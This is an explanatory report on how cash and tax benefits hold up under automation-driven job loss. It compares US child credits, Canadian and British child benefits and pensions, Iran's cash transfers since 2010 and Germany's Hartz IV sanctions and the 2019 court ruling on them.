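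The table shows what the two credits pay in a full year, under the 2021 and 2026 rules, to a single parent with children aged four and eight and no income except wages. Amounts are in each year's dollars.

| Yearly earnings | 2021 Child Tax Credit | 2021 EITC | 2021 total | 2026 Child Tax Credit | 2026 EITC | 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6,600 | $0 | $6,600 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $6,600 | $4,000 | $10,600 | $1,125 | $4,000 | $5,125 |
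| $30,000 | $6,600 | $3,773 | $10,373 | $3,985 | $6,029 | $10,014 |

At $10,000 of earnings, the 2026 Child Tax Credit is 15% of $7,500, or $1,125. At $30,000, the parent owes $585 in income tax, which the credit cancels, and gets the maximum refund of $3,400. Prices rose by roughly 22% between 2021 and 2026, so the 2021 credit of $6,600 would be worth about $8,000 in 2026 dollars.

Suppose automation takes the $30,000 job and the parent finds no other. After a full year without work, the parent loses $10,014 in credits under the current rules, as well as the wages. Under the 2021 rules, the parent would lose $3,773 in credits and keep $6,600. A parent who loses the $10,000 job loses all $5,125 in credits under the current rules, but would have kept $6,600 of $10,600 under the 2021 rules. The parent who already earned nothing sees no change, and gets no credit under the current rules.

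The parent loses the credits only after a delay. If the $30,000 job ends on 30 June 2026, the parent has earned $15,000 for the year and receives $7,875 in early 2027. Unemployment benefits do not count as earnings, so if the parent finds no work in 2027, the refund in early 2028 is zero. By then the unemployment benefits will probably have run out too.

The same table contains the strongest argument for the current design, which is its larger reward for working. Taking a $30,000 job now brings $10,014 in credits, compared with $3,773 under the 2021 rules. But if automation removes the jobs that people would otherwise take, the phase-in no longer changes behaviour and only excludes people without enough earnings.

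Under current rules, the two credits help workers much more when automation lowers their pay than when it eliminates it. A single parent of two whose pay falls from $60,000 to $20,000 gains $7,316 from the EITC and loses $1,775 from the Child Tax Credit. The net gain of $5,541 replaces about 14% of the lost wages.

### A thousand dollars at birth

The 2025 law also created a payment that depends on neither work nor income. According to the IRS, the government will put $1,000 into an investment account, called a Trump account, for each child who is a US citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The payment is a small version of universal basic capital, the idea of giving every citizen income-producing assets. Several proposals for an automated economy would take this idea much further.

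The payment has an administrative burden because the child needs a Social Security number and a parent normally has to file a form. Parents had filed 2 million forms by February 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS proposes regulations for Trump accounts pilot program*. The Treasury may also open accounts for eligible children who have none (Journal of Accountancy, *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts*), which could reduce the number who miss out.

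The account must hold low-cost index funds, and the family can't withdraw money before the child turns 18 except in a few cases, PLANSPONSOR reports. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in today's money after 18 years. After adjusting for inflation, that is less than a third of what the 2021 Child Tax Credit paid the parent in the example in one year. It also can't help a family that loses its income while the child is young.

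Like the 2021 payments, the $1,000 has an end date. Families can still open accounts for children born after 2028, and relatives and employers can pay into them. But without a new law, the government will add nothing, and most of the benefit will go to children whose families have money to save.

### What has lasted

Support for people on low incomes has grown more than many scholars of the welfare state would have expected. Brookings (2022) compared mandatory federal programmes, which do not depend on yearly appropriations, from 1979 to 2019. Adjusted for inflation and population growth, spending on programmes for people with low incomes, including the EITC, food stamps and Medicaid, grew by 3.4% a year, while spending on the main universal programmes grew by 2.4%. Mettler told Salon (2018) that conservatives had gutted only one major social policy since the 1980s, the cash welfare programme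 that Congress abolished in 1996.

Medicaid makes up much of the targeted spending in these figures, and it grew partly because medical care became more expensive. Both assessments also predate the 2025 cuts to food stamps and Medicaid. In April 2025, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Medicaid, SNAP Benefits and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (2025) found that majorities of both parties wanted to maintain or increase spending on such programmes. Three months later, Congress cut food stamps and Medicaid but left the EITC alone. Public support alone can't explain the difference. The EITC had the advantages of being a tax measure and of going only to people with earnings.

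Those same features would reduce payments if jobs disappeared permanently. If a million single parents like the one in the example lost $30,000 jobs and found no others, the two credits would pay them about $10 billion a year less. This would happen without a vote in Congress or any change to the credits' rules. It would be drift in Hacker's sense, and indexation would not prevent it.

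## Universal child benefits and pensions in Canada and Britain

Parents in Canada or Britain who lose a job keep their child benefits, whereas an American parent with no earnings gets no child tax credit. Both countries have also paid pensioners regardless of income. Governments have since added income tests to all four programmes described here and let most of them lose value, but none requires anyone to work.

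### Canada's family allowance

Canada's Parliament created the family allowance in 1944, and the first cheques went to mothers in July 1945. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada Child Benefit (CCB)*, Prime Minister William Lyon Mackenzie King was losing support to the left and wanted a policy that would win votes. Most economists also expected mass unemployment after the war and thought the payments would keep families spending. Mothers received up to $8 a month for each child under 16.

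Canada's family allowance had an income test for its first two years. The test linked each mother's payment to her husband's payroll deductions, and the government dropped it in 1947 because it was too cumbersome, as Milligan (2016) explains in *The Tax Recognition of Children in Canada*. After that the payment went to rich and poor alike, and Parliament hardly raised it. Prices roughly doubled between 1949 and 1974, so a payment that stayed at $5 lost about half its value.

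In 1972 the Liberal government tried to bring the income test back. The poorest 36% of families would have received the full allowance, the next 34% part of it and the rest nothing. The bill did not get through the Commons before that October's election, which left the Liberals dependent on the New Democratic Party, a strong defender of universal payments. From 1974 the Liberals instead paid $20 a month for every child under 18. The allowance rose with prices and counted as taxable income, so even the richest parents kept part of it. A parent who paid tax at 40% kept $12 of the $20.

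Five years later the government cut the allowance from $25.68 to $20 and introduced a refundable credit of $200 a year per child, which shrank by five cents for each dollar of family income above $18,000. This was layering in Hacker's sense. According to McKenzie (1989), in *Social Security and Social Welfare Legislation in Canada*, the government limited increases in the allowance to 6% in 1983 and 5% in 1984 but let the credit rise fully with prices. From 1986 the allowance rose only by the amount of inflation above 3%.

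In *The Budget Speech* (Wilson, 1989), Canada's finance minister, Michael Wilson, proposed a clawback of the family allowance. Parents would repay 15% of their individual net income above $50,000, up to the full allowance. At the 1988 rate, a parent with two children received about $777 a year. Once the rule was fully in force, that parent would repay $300 on an income of $52,000 and the full $777 on about $55,200. Wilson expected the change to affect 14% of the 3.8 million recipients, or about 530,000, and argued that the allowance would remain universal.

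In 1993 the Canadian government replaced the family allowance with a Child Tax Benefit, which also absorbed the refundable child tax credit and a tax credit for dependants. The new benefit paid up to $85 a month per child and shrank once family income passed $25,921. The allowance had paid about $35 a month in its last year. Tamarack Institute's *The Introduction and Evolution of Child Benefits in Canada* describes its end as unopposed. This case fits Hacker's argument that weakened programmes are easier to eliminate well, because by 1992 the poorest families were getting more from the refundable credit than from the allowance, and the richest had to repay their allowance.

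### A flat payment returns for ten years

In 2006, Stephen Harper's Conservatives brought back a flat payment, the Universal Child Care Benefit, which gave parents $100 a month for each child under six. Families received it whatever their income, though the lower-earning parent paid tax on it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *The introduction and evolution of child benefits in Canada* notes how closely it resembled the cancelled family allowance. The amount did not change until 2015, when the government added $60 a month for every child under 18. It paid the first months of the increase as a lump sum in July, three months before an election.

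After the Conservatives lost the election, the new Liberal government replaced the flat payment and the older income-tested benefits in 2016 with the Canada Child Benefit, worth up to $6,400 a year for a child under six and $5,400 for an older one. The amount falls as family income rises above $30,000. Milligan calculated that a couple with one earner, two children and an income of $50,000 received $9,219 in federal child benefits in 2016, up from $4,408 in 2014. The same kind of couple received less than in 2015 if their income was above $106,200, and nothing if it was above $189,200.

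The Canada Child Benefit reached 3.7 million families in its second year. It has risen with prices since 2018, and in 2024–25 it paid up to $7,787 for a young child.

### Old Age Security

Canada's public pension began with a means test, which the government later removed. Under a 1927 law, only poor people aged 70 or over received pensions. From January 1952, Old Age Security paid everyone over 70 who met the residence rules, and by 1970 the qualifying age had fallen to 65. In 1967 the government added an income-tested supplement for poorer pensioners, and from 1973 the basic pension rose with prices every quarter.

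In his budget of May 1985, *Securing Economic Renewal*, Wilson proposed raising both the pension and the family allowance only by the part of inflation above 3%. With inflation at 4%, a pension would rise by 1% a year and lose about 14% of its purchasing power in five years. Wilson noted that benefits were indexed regardless of the recipient's income, and he left the supplement for poor pensioners fully indexed. The government expected the limit on pensions to save $1.6 billion by 1990, according to the Port Perry Star's *The Pensions* (1985).

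Pensioners protested on Parliament Hill. On camera, a retiree named Solange Denis told Prime Minister Brian Mulroney that he had lied to voters and warned him that it would be "Goodbye Charlie Brown". According to StrategyCorp's *Goodbye Charlie Brown*, people credit those three words with weakening his resolve to cut the deficit. Manitoba's legislature condemned the plan unanimously, as did Nova Scotia's Conservative premier, according to reports cited in a question in the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan (1985).

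On 27 June, five weeks after the budget, Wilson withdrew the limit on pensions. He made up the money by extending a surtax on large companies and raising the tax on petrol. A national women's organisation announced a petition against the same limit on family allowances, but Parliament passed that limit the following January.

Pensioners did not avoid every cut. The 1989 clawback applied to them on the same terms as to parents, and Wilson expected it to affect about 4% of the three million recipients. At that year's rate, a pensioner with an income of roughly $75,900 repaid the whole pension. The clawback is still in force. In 1994 the government also began withdrawing a separate tax credit for older people as their income rose. According to finance department figures cited in the debates on openparliament.ca (1994), the change affected 800,000 out of 2.6 million people.

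The next plan went much further. According to an analysis on the site of Maytree, a Canadian anti-poverty foundation, the 1995 budget was a move towards replacing Old Age Security and its supplement with a single income-tested benefit. The government then proposed a Seniors Benefit that would guarantee $11,420 a year to a single pensioner and $18,440 to a couple, and would shrink as a couple's combined income rose. Everything Zoomer's *The Seniors Benefit* (2006) lists demands including individual assessment for each spouse and an exemption from any clawback for poorer pensioners. The government dropped the plan in 1998.

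### Britain's Child Benefit

Until 2013, Child Benefit went to every British family with children. The coalition government that took office in 2010 first froze the benefit's rates for three years. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, calculated in *Child Benefit* (TUC, 2013) that a family with two children would lose more than £1,000 between 2011 and 2016.

In October 2010 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced that families with a higher-rate taxpayer would lose child benefit. He put the saving at £1 billion a year, and sixteen days later the government revised this to £2.5 billion, according to the House of Commons Library's *Child benefit for higher rate taxpayers* (2010). About 1.8 million families stood to lose the benefit. In 2012 Osborne softened the plan. From January 2013 a parent, or a parent's partner, with an income above £50,000 paid an extra tax equal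 to 1% of the benefit for every £100 over that line, so at £60,000 the tax cancelled the whole benefit.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) reported in *Stealthy changes mean that soon one in five families with children* (IFS, 2019) that the charge cost one million families some or all of their benefit in its first full year and saved £1.6 billion. The government then kept the threshold at £50,000 while prices and wages rose. By 2019–20 the charge affected 1.4 million families, 270,000 of them because the threshold had not risen with prices, according to the IFS. The higher-rate tax threshold had also risen to £50,000 by then, so roughly the same families were losing money as would have under the plan Osborne had abandoned.

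The charge also applies to each parent's income separately. The benefit for two children was worth £1,793 in 2019–20. A single parent earning £60,000 lost all of it, while a couple earning £50,000 each kept all of it. Gingerbread's *The impact of the High Income Child Benefit Charge* (2025) quotes the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis, who called this unfair and said that even the chancellor had admitted it to him.

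Many parents responded by giving up the payment. The number of families opting out rose from 397,000 in August 2013 to 624,000 in August 2020, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The number receiving it had risen every year before the charge, but fell from 7.92 million in 2012 to 6.91 million by the time LCP published *One million fewer families on Child Benefit since High Income charge introduced* (2024). A parent who stays home with young children and never claims can also miss state pension credits, so some families lost more than the tax was meant to take.

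In April 2024 the government raised the threshold to £60,000 and the point of full withdrawal to £80,000. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group noted that this only partly made up for more than ten years of inflation, and that the charge still ignored total household income (LITRG, 2024).

### The Winter Fuel Payment

Britain introduced the Winter Fuel Payment in 1997 to help pensioners with heating costs. It was worth £200 a household, or £300 if someone was 80 or over. On 29 July 2024, weeks after Labour won the election, Chancellor Rachel Reeves limited it in England and Wales to households on Pension Credit (a top-up for poor pensioners) or a similar means-tested benefit. According to Pensions Age's *The winter fuel saga*, 10.8 million pensioners had received the payment the previous winter, and the government expected 1.5 million to keep it. The expected saving was £1.4 billion.

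The line was harsh partly because the government wanted the money that same year. A minister later told the House of Lords, in a debate published in Westminster Brief's *Winter Fuel Payment*, that a test based on taxable income could not have produced savings quickly enough. Pension Credit already had a list of recipients, but the Resolution Foundation's *Cold comfort* pointed out at the time that many poor pensioners never claim it and others have incomes just above its limit. The government itself estimated that the cut would push another 50,000 pensioners into relative poverty that year, according to Age UK's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2024).

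On 9 June 2025 the British government restored the Winter Fuel Payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000. About nine million people, over three-quarters of pensioners in England and Wales, qualified again. The press release *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter* put the cost at £1.25 billion and the saving, compared with paying everyone, at £450 million. Around two million pensioners above the limit receive the money and then repay all of it through the tax system, unless they opt out first.

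### Why pensioners won and parents mostly did not

The table sets out what became of the main cuts.

| Change | Who lost money | Expected saving | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1985: limit on indexing pensions | All pensioners, over 2.5 million | $1.6 billion by 1990 | Withdrawn after five weeks |
| Canada, 1986: limit on indexing family allowances | All recipients, about 3.8 million | – | Lasted until the allowance ended |
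| Canada, 1989: pension clawback | About 120,000 pensioners | – | Still in force |
| Canada, 1989: family allowance clawback | About 530,000 recipients | – | Stricter income test in 1993 |
| Britain, 2013: Child Benefit charge | 1 million families | £1.6 billion a year | Threshold frozen for 11 years, then raised |
| Britain, 2024: Winter Fuel Payment | About 9.3 million pensioners | £1.4 billion a year | Mostly reversed after ten months |

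Canada's 1985 budget is the best test because it proposed the same rule for pensioners and families with children. The government dropped the rule only for pensioners, although there were more families. This may be partly because pensioners stood to lose more. At inflation of 3% or more, the rule would have cost a pensioner on the 1984 rate of $266 a month about $8 a month in the first year, and a parent about $1 a month per child. Many pensioners also had no other way to raise their income.

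The other cases suggest that the number of people who lost money mattered as much as their age. The 1989 clawback took money from one pensioner in 25, all of them well off, and it lasted. The Winter Fuel cut took money from 86% of recipients, including many with very little, and the government could not sustain it. The Child Benefit charge applied to one family in eight at first, and inflation gradually brought in more.

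Parents have slowly recovered some losses. Britain scrapped its two-child limit from April 2026. For nine years, the limit had denied most families means-tested support for a third or later child (Full Fact, *Child poverty and the two-child benefit limit*). But since 2010, increases in the state pension have left British pensioner households about £900 a year better off, while working-age families on benefits have lost about £1,500, according to the Resolution Foundation's *What should the government prioritise when tackling its welfare trilemma*.

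### For and against the income test

Supporters of income tests start with cost. Old Age Security cost $80.3 billion in 2024–25, and about 16% of that went to retirees with household incomes above $100,000, according to *Ottawa's Spring Economic Statement* by Generation Squeeze, which campaigns for younger Canadians. The group would spend some of this money, almost $13 billion a year, on student grants and child care. The Resolution Foundation makes a similar argument about fuel payments. Three in ten British pensioners were poor in 1997, but pensioners are now half as likely as children to be poor.

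Low earners can also gain directly from income testing. The poorest Canadian families got $35 a month per child from the family allowance in 1992, plus the credit. By 2015 an income-tested system paid them as much as $312.50 a month for an only child. Critics of the 1989 clawback had warned that the programme would be easier to cut once it was no longer universal, but according to a Government of Canada history, child benefits have grown substantially since. The totals support that, though nobody can know what a universal allowance would have paid by now.

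Limiting a universal benefit by income can save less than it seems. In *The Federal Deficit and Universality of Social Programs* (Wrobel, 1989), a parliamentary economist estimated what Canada would save by ending the pension above various incomes. A cutoff of $45,000 would have taken it from 100,000 people and saved $260 million, about 3% of its cost. A cutoff of $20,000 would have saved $1,254 million, but taken it from almost 500,000 people, many of them on modest incomes. Britain faced the same trade-off in 2025, when exempting most pensioners from a benefit cut reduced the saving from £1.4 billion to £450 million.

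Income tests also reduce the reward for earning more. In 2019–20, a British parent of two earning between £50,000 and £60,000 lost £179 of Child Benefit for each extra £1,000, on top of ordinary tax. Another objection is about fairness between people with the same income. If two couples each earn $200,000, and one is raising three children while the other has none, Canada now gives the parents little or nothing for the extra expense. The House of Commons Finance Committee noted that after 1993 the income tax no longer recognised the essential costs of supporting children.

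Technology has weakened one practical argument for universal payments, that income tests are hard to administer. Canada gave up its income test in 1947 because it could not run one, and Milligan links the return of income-testing after 1978 to the computerisation of the tax system. Britain can now recover fuel payments from two million pensioners without asking any of them to fill in a form. Because this kind of test avoids the low take-up that made Britain's 2024 test so damaging, future governments will find it easier to adopt.

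### Why nobody had to work

Canada came closest to a work condition for child benefits in 1993, when it introduced the Child Tax Benefit with a supplement of up to $500 a year that only parents earning more than $3,750 could get. The supplement was modelled on the American Earned Income Tax Credit and lasted until 1997. Its replacement went to low-income families with or without a job. Provinces could deduct it from their welfare payments, but a parent who left welfare for work kept it, at least until the family's income passed a limit. Milligan cites evidence that this raised employment among single mothers and reduced their use of welfare.

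Pensions are weak evidence of how governments would treat working-age adults, because few people expect a 75-year-old to look for a job. Child benefits are better evidence because they go to parents, most of whom could be asked to work. One possible reason governments have not required work is that the payments were small, and for most families they still are. But the Canada Child Benefit has no work condition even for families earning less than $10,000 a year, for whom it supplies about 68% of income.

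## Iran's cash payments since 2010

Iran has never made its cash payment depend on work either, but the payment lost value far faster than any in Canada or Britain. In December 2010 the government cut fuel and bread subsidies and began sending nearly every resident the same monthly sum, soon fixed at 455,000 rials. That sum was worth about $45 at the time and is worth 15 cents at the exchange rate of late November 2026. Later governments paid larger sums to fewer people, and the newest payment is credit that recipients can spend only on listed goods.

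### Cash in exchange for cheap fuel

Iran had long sold fuel at home for a small fraction of its price abroad. In 2008 petrol cost about 10 US cents a litre, according to *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper whose third author ran the reform as a deputy minister. Cheap fuel encouraged waste and smuggling, and richer households gained most because they used more of it. But the economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani (2015) argues that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted to redistribute income, not reduce waste, and that replacing cheap energy with cash looked like the most effective way to do it.

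A law of January 2010 required domestic energy prices to reach 90% of export prices within five years. At least half of the extra revenue would go to households, 30% to companies and the rest to the government's own energy bills. Ahmadinejad announced the first increases on television on 18 December 2010, and some prices rose as much as twentyfold. The price of petrol rose from 1,000 rials a litre to 4,000 within a ration and 7,000 beyond it.

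The payments reached more than 70 million people and equalled 28% of the median household's income per person, according to Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei's *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018). Alaska's dividend, by comparison, added about 3% to average income in 2009. *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?*, by the same two economists for the International Growth Centre, puts Iran's payments at 55% of income for a minimum-wage worker with a family of four. After higher energy bills, the transfer was still worth 44.3% of income to the poorest fifth of households and 3.2% to the richest. The Economic Research Forum (2017) reported that poverty and inequality both fell.

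### Why everyone could claim it

The law did not say who should receive the money. The government first planned to pay the poorest 30% to 50% of Iranians, and later the poorest 70%. Its statistical office began collecting information on household finances in April 2010, but the information was self-reported, and officials concluded that they could not screen families properly. Excluding better-off families was also risky, because they used the most energy and would be angriest about the new prices. The government therefore let anyone living in Iran apply, though officials encouraged the richest not to.

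The government also used the timing of the payments to win consent for higher prices. Starting in October 2010, it deposited 800,000 rials per person, about two months' payments, in household bank accounts and froze the money until the day prices rose. Families could see the money in their accounts, so many looked forward to the increase. Bolivia and Pakistan tried to raise fuel prices within days of Iran's increase but gave up because of public opposition.

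Paying everyone was therefore the government's second choice. It did so because it could not measure incomes and needed the middle class to accept higher fuel prices. Neither reason was likely to last, since officials would eventually get better data and Iranians would get used to the new prices.

### What inflation did to a fixed sum

The law did not tie the payment to the cost of living. The table applies published yearly inflation rates to the main monthly payment that most recipients got. It excludes a separate payment the government added in November 2019, when it raised petrol prices. The rates for 2024 and 2025 are IMF figures that DW reported, and the last rate is the average for the twelve months to October 2026, from Abraham (2026), *Iran cuts subsidies as US blockade deepens economic crisis*. Statistical agencies disagree by several percentage points in some years, so the last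 column is approximate.

| Year | Rise in prices | Monthly cash per person (rials) | Purchasing power compared with 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | 455,000 | 100% |
| 2012 | 27% | 455,000 | 79% |
| 2013 | 37% | 455,000 | 58% |
| 2014 | 17% | 455,000 | 49% |
| 2015 | 12% | 455,000 | 44% |
| 2016 | 7% | 455,000 | 41% |
| 2017 | 8% | 455,000 | 38% |
| 2018 | 18% | 455,000 | 32% |
| 2019 | 40% | 455,000 | 23% |
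| 2020 | 31% | 455,000 | 18% |
| 2021 | 43% | 455,000 | 12% |
| 2022 | 43% | 3 million (from May) | 56% |
| 2023 | 45% | 3 million | 39% |
| 2024 | 32% | 3 million | 29% |
| 2025 | 42% | 3 million | 21% |
| 2026 | 77% | 3 million, plus food credit | 12% without the credit |

The fuel revenue that funded the payments also lost value. Petrol at 7,000 rials a litre brought in 70 cents in 2010, but would have brought in only 22 cents at the 2015 exchange rate of 32,000 rials to the dollar. As the rial fell, the fuel subsidy grew again and the revenue that could have paid for a larger transfer disappeared. By April 2014 the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) had concluded that depreciation and inflation had significantly undermined the first phase of the reform.

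Attempts to cut the payment openly went badly. In 2014 President Hassan Rouhani's government asked better-off Iranians to give it up, and more than 70 million people signed up again. In December 2017 Rouhani's draft budget proposed ending the programme. Parliament rejected the proposal, which Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei think may have helped set off the urban protests of that winter. By then inflation had already eroded more than 60% of the payment's value, and over the next four years it eroded most of the rest.

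### What the payments did to work

Many Iranians believed that the cash made poor people lazy, and the two economists suspect that this belief motivated Rouhani's plan. They tested the belief in two ways, using surveys that followed the same households over time.

About 30% of households did not register in time and received no transfers for the first three months. The study compared changes in work between these households and those paid from the start, and found no difference. The second test used the size of the payment, after subtracting the extra cost of energy, as a share of each household's budget. If cash discourages work, households for which this share was larger should have cut their hours more.

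Neither hours worked nor participation in the labour force fell, and women and self-employed men worked more. One suggested explanation is that the money helped women pay for childcare or transport and helped the self-employed expand their businesses. An earlier version, *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2017), found an exception among young people, who had weak ties to the labour market.

The first test is weaker because late applicants could have changed their plans before the money arrived. Guillaume and colleagues record that officials had promised them back payments. The study using this test argues, however, that poor households can rarely borrow against future income to work less. Tighter American sanctions in 2012 also reduced the demand for labour, which makes later years hard to interpret.

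The second test is more persuasive because the payment was so large for the poorest families. This makes the test better evidence than Alaska's about a substantial payment, but it covers only the period before inflation had greatly reduced the money's value. The average payment, like Alaska's dividend, was also well below what people need to live on.

### From cash for all to credit for food

As the cash lost value, the state went back to subsidising prices. After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, the government sold dollars to importers of food and other basics at 42,000 rials each, far below the market rate. According to *Challenges for food subsidy reform*, a paper from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, the policy used up about $100 billion of foreign reserves in four years. The government did cut the petrol subsidy in November 2019 and paid the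 proceeds to about 60 million people, but the higher price still set off widespread protests.

In May 2022, President Ebrahim Raisi stopped providing cheap dollars for most imported goods and offered Iranians cash payments of 3 to 4 million rials a month ($10.50 to $14), with the larger sum for the poorest. The payments went to nine of the ten income groups, excluding only the richest, as Financial Tribune's *Government Changes Import Subsidy Allocation System* reported. Officials had judged an income test impractical in 2010, but it had since become possible, much as it did in Canada once the country computerised its tax system. Protests followed, and Salehi Isfahani, in *Iran Food Subsidy Reform Impacts Living Standards*, linked their timing to the rise in food prices.

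The government made another exchange of this kind in January 2026, when shopkeepers' protests over the falling rial had already spread to many cities. President Masoud Pezeshkian withdrew a later version of the cheap dollar for everything except medicine and wheat. In return, each person would get 10 million rials a month, then worth about $7. According to the National Iranian American Council's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates*, the money arrives as credit on a card that works in more than 268,000 shops, unspent credit carries over, and the older cash payments continue. The government also added around 20 million people to the system, which suggests that by 2025 more than a fifth of the population had been outside it.

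The 2026 scheme widened eligibility but restricted spending. A government spokeswoman said it would protect purchasing power, control inflation and secure food supplies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests*. Credit is a reasonable choice when prices are out of control, because the state regulates what shops may charge for the listed goods. But if the aim was to get poor families to buy food, cash had already done that. Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour, in *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor*, found that the original payments led poor families to spend a larger share of their budgets on food and to eat more food rich in protein and vitamins.

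The Jerusalem Post reported that the government first announced the credit for four months and did not say whether it would continue. It did continue, but it did not keep up with prices. Food that cost 10 million rials in October 2025 cost more than 21 million a year later. In July 2026 a member of parliament complained that the government had lengthened the list of eligible goods from 11 items to dozens instead of raising the amount, according to Radio Farda's report on prices and the food coupon (2026). When an increase of 5 million rials was discussed in October, Asgari (2026) objected on the Iranian site Kiyan Online that it would not buy a chicken. On 27 October the government was still preparing a larger coupon, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

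Eligibility has narrowed again. In October, *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026) put the number at risk of losing the credit at 15 million. It was published on an opposition website with an interest in a high figure, but the news site IsraelInfo (2026), summarizing reports in the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, also says that millions have lost the right to food coupons. In late November the government began offering credit against future welfare payments (Hakam, 2026, *Iran Turns to Advance Payments of Welfare Benefits*), which gives households more to spend now and less later.

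### Sanctions, war and the design of the payment

Much of this would have happened to any payment in Iran. Prices rose fastest after the sanctions of 2012 and 2018 and after the wars that began in 2025 and 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the rial lost 60% of its value in the months after the twelve-day war of June 2025. The Washington Post estimates that the American naval blockade, reinstated in July 2026, costs Iran $3 billion to $4 billion a month in revenue. "We have no money," Pezeshkian said on television. A government this short of money would struggle to keep up any payment it had promised to 90 million people.

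But the payment's early loss of value was due more to its design, a fixed sum of 455,000 rials, than to the sanctions. Inflation was 12.8% just before the reform. If it had stayed there, the payment would still have lost about 70% of its value by 2021, compared with the 88% it did lose. The sanctions sped up the decline, but the payment would have become small under any government that never raised it.

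Indexing the payment to inflation would have been expensive, because keeping its 2011 value would have meant paying about 14.5 million rials a month by 2025, nearly five times what most people got. A middle course would have been to set the payment as a share of oil export revenue. Iran sells its oil in dollars, so the payment would have risen when the rial fell, but it would also have shrunk whenever sanctions cut the volume sold.

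The government caused some of the inflation itself. The Middle East Research and Information Project (2026) points out that ending the cheap exchange rate during a currency crisis sped up price rises that were already rapid and shifted the cost onto households. Officials offered the credit because they knew prices would jump.

### How much other countries can learn from it

None of the other cases had inflation like Iran's, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide for a country with a stable currency. Iran's politics are also unusual because the state is partly funded by oil, which makes it less dependent on taxpayers' consent, and it can cut a benefit without fearing defeat in a free election. In early 2026 security forces killed thousands of people to end the protests, according to *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (Associated Press, in Naharnet,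 2026). Recipients who cannot organise safely are badly placed to defend a payment, so payments should hold up better in democracies.

However, Iran's lack of democracy makes parliament's refusal to abolish the cash payments in a single step more informative. Yet nobody in power made up for inflation until the government needed consent for another price rise. Governments added money in 2019, 2022 and 2026, each time to compensate for a subsidy they were cutting. Pensioners in Canada stopped a cut within five weeks because the budget announced it. In Iran, inflation reduced what the 455,000-rial payment could buy to an eighth of its original value, and no budget had to announce the loss.

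The change in targeting probably applies more widely too, because governments with good tax records can already tell rich from poor.

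## Germany's minimum income and its sanctions

Germany's constitution gives everyone in need a right to a minimum income, whereas Iranians had no legal claim to a payment of any particular value and lost most of what they received to inflation. In 2019 Germany's highest court used that right to strike down the harshest penalties for people who broke the rules of the main benefit. But the benefit has always required people who can work to look for a job, and since July 2026 someone who misses three appointments in a row can lose all of it, including the money for rent.

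### Hartz IV

Until 2005, Germany had two benefits for unemployed people who could not claim unemployment insurance. One paid about half of a person's former net wage, with no time limit, and the other paid a flat minimum. Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens merged them in January 2005 for everyone able to work. Germans called the new benefit Hartz IV, after Peter Hartz, the Volkswagen manager whose commission had proposed the reform. It paid a flat rate for food, clothes and other daily needs, plus reasonable rent and heating, and fell as other income rose.

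Recipients had to apply for jobs, attend courses and accept almost any legal work. From 2007, a first breach cut the basic rate by 30% for three months, and a second within a year cut it by 60%. A third stopped all support, including rent, heating and health insurance contributions. The basic rate for a single adult was €424 a month in 2019, so a 30% cut left about €297 and a 60% cut about €170. The rules were stricter for people under 25 (DW, *German welfare sanctions are 'unconstitutional'*, 2019), who could lose the whole basic rate at the first breach.

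Job centres sanctioned 3.1% of employable recipients in an average month of 2019, and 8.3% at least once during the year, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Large drop in the number of sanctions over the past year*. More than three-quarters of sanctions were for missed appointments, each of which cut the recipient's benefit by 10%. Far fewer were for refusing a job.

### The 2019 ruling

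The test case came from a trained warehouse clerk. His job centre proposed a warehouse job, he told the employer that he would rather work in sales, and the job centre cut his basic rate by 30%. When he then failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job, it raised the cut to 60%. He sued, and the local court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether such cuts were lawful. The Constitutional Court's official summary of its judgment of 5 November 2019, *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019), sets out the judges' reasoning.

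The judges started from two articles of the constitution, one protecting human dignity and the other making Germany a social state. Together these oblige the state to secure a minimum that allows a dignified life. People do not have to earn this protection by supporting themselves. American courts never recognised a right to such a minimum.

The right does not make the payment unconditional, however. The legislature may reserve the benefit for people who cannot support themselves. The judges reasoned that the legislature may therefore also require recipients to help end their own need, above all through paid work. Recipients can reasonably be expected to take a job below their training, and this duty is not forced labour. But such duties restrict people's freedom, so they must be suitable, necessary and reasonable for getting people out of need.

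Cutting someone's benefits for breaking a duty is hard to justify, because their needs stay the same. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a sanction only if it leads people to cooperate. It also held that the longer a rule has been in force, the less the legislature may rely on assumptions about its effects. Job centres had been imposing these sanctions for more than a decade, so Parliament could have studied their effects.

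On that standard, the judges upheld the 30% cut because they found it plausible that it deters people from breaking the rules and that a milder cut would work less well. But job centres had to be able to waive it in cases of extreme hardship, and to end it once the person cooperated or credibly promised to. The judges rejected the 60% cut because its effects had not been studied well enough, and repeating a smaller cut or making it last longer might have worked as well. They also rejected the complete stop because they saw no evidence that it was necessary, and doubted that someone without money for food, rent or health insurance would still be willing to cooperate.

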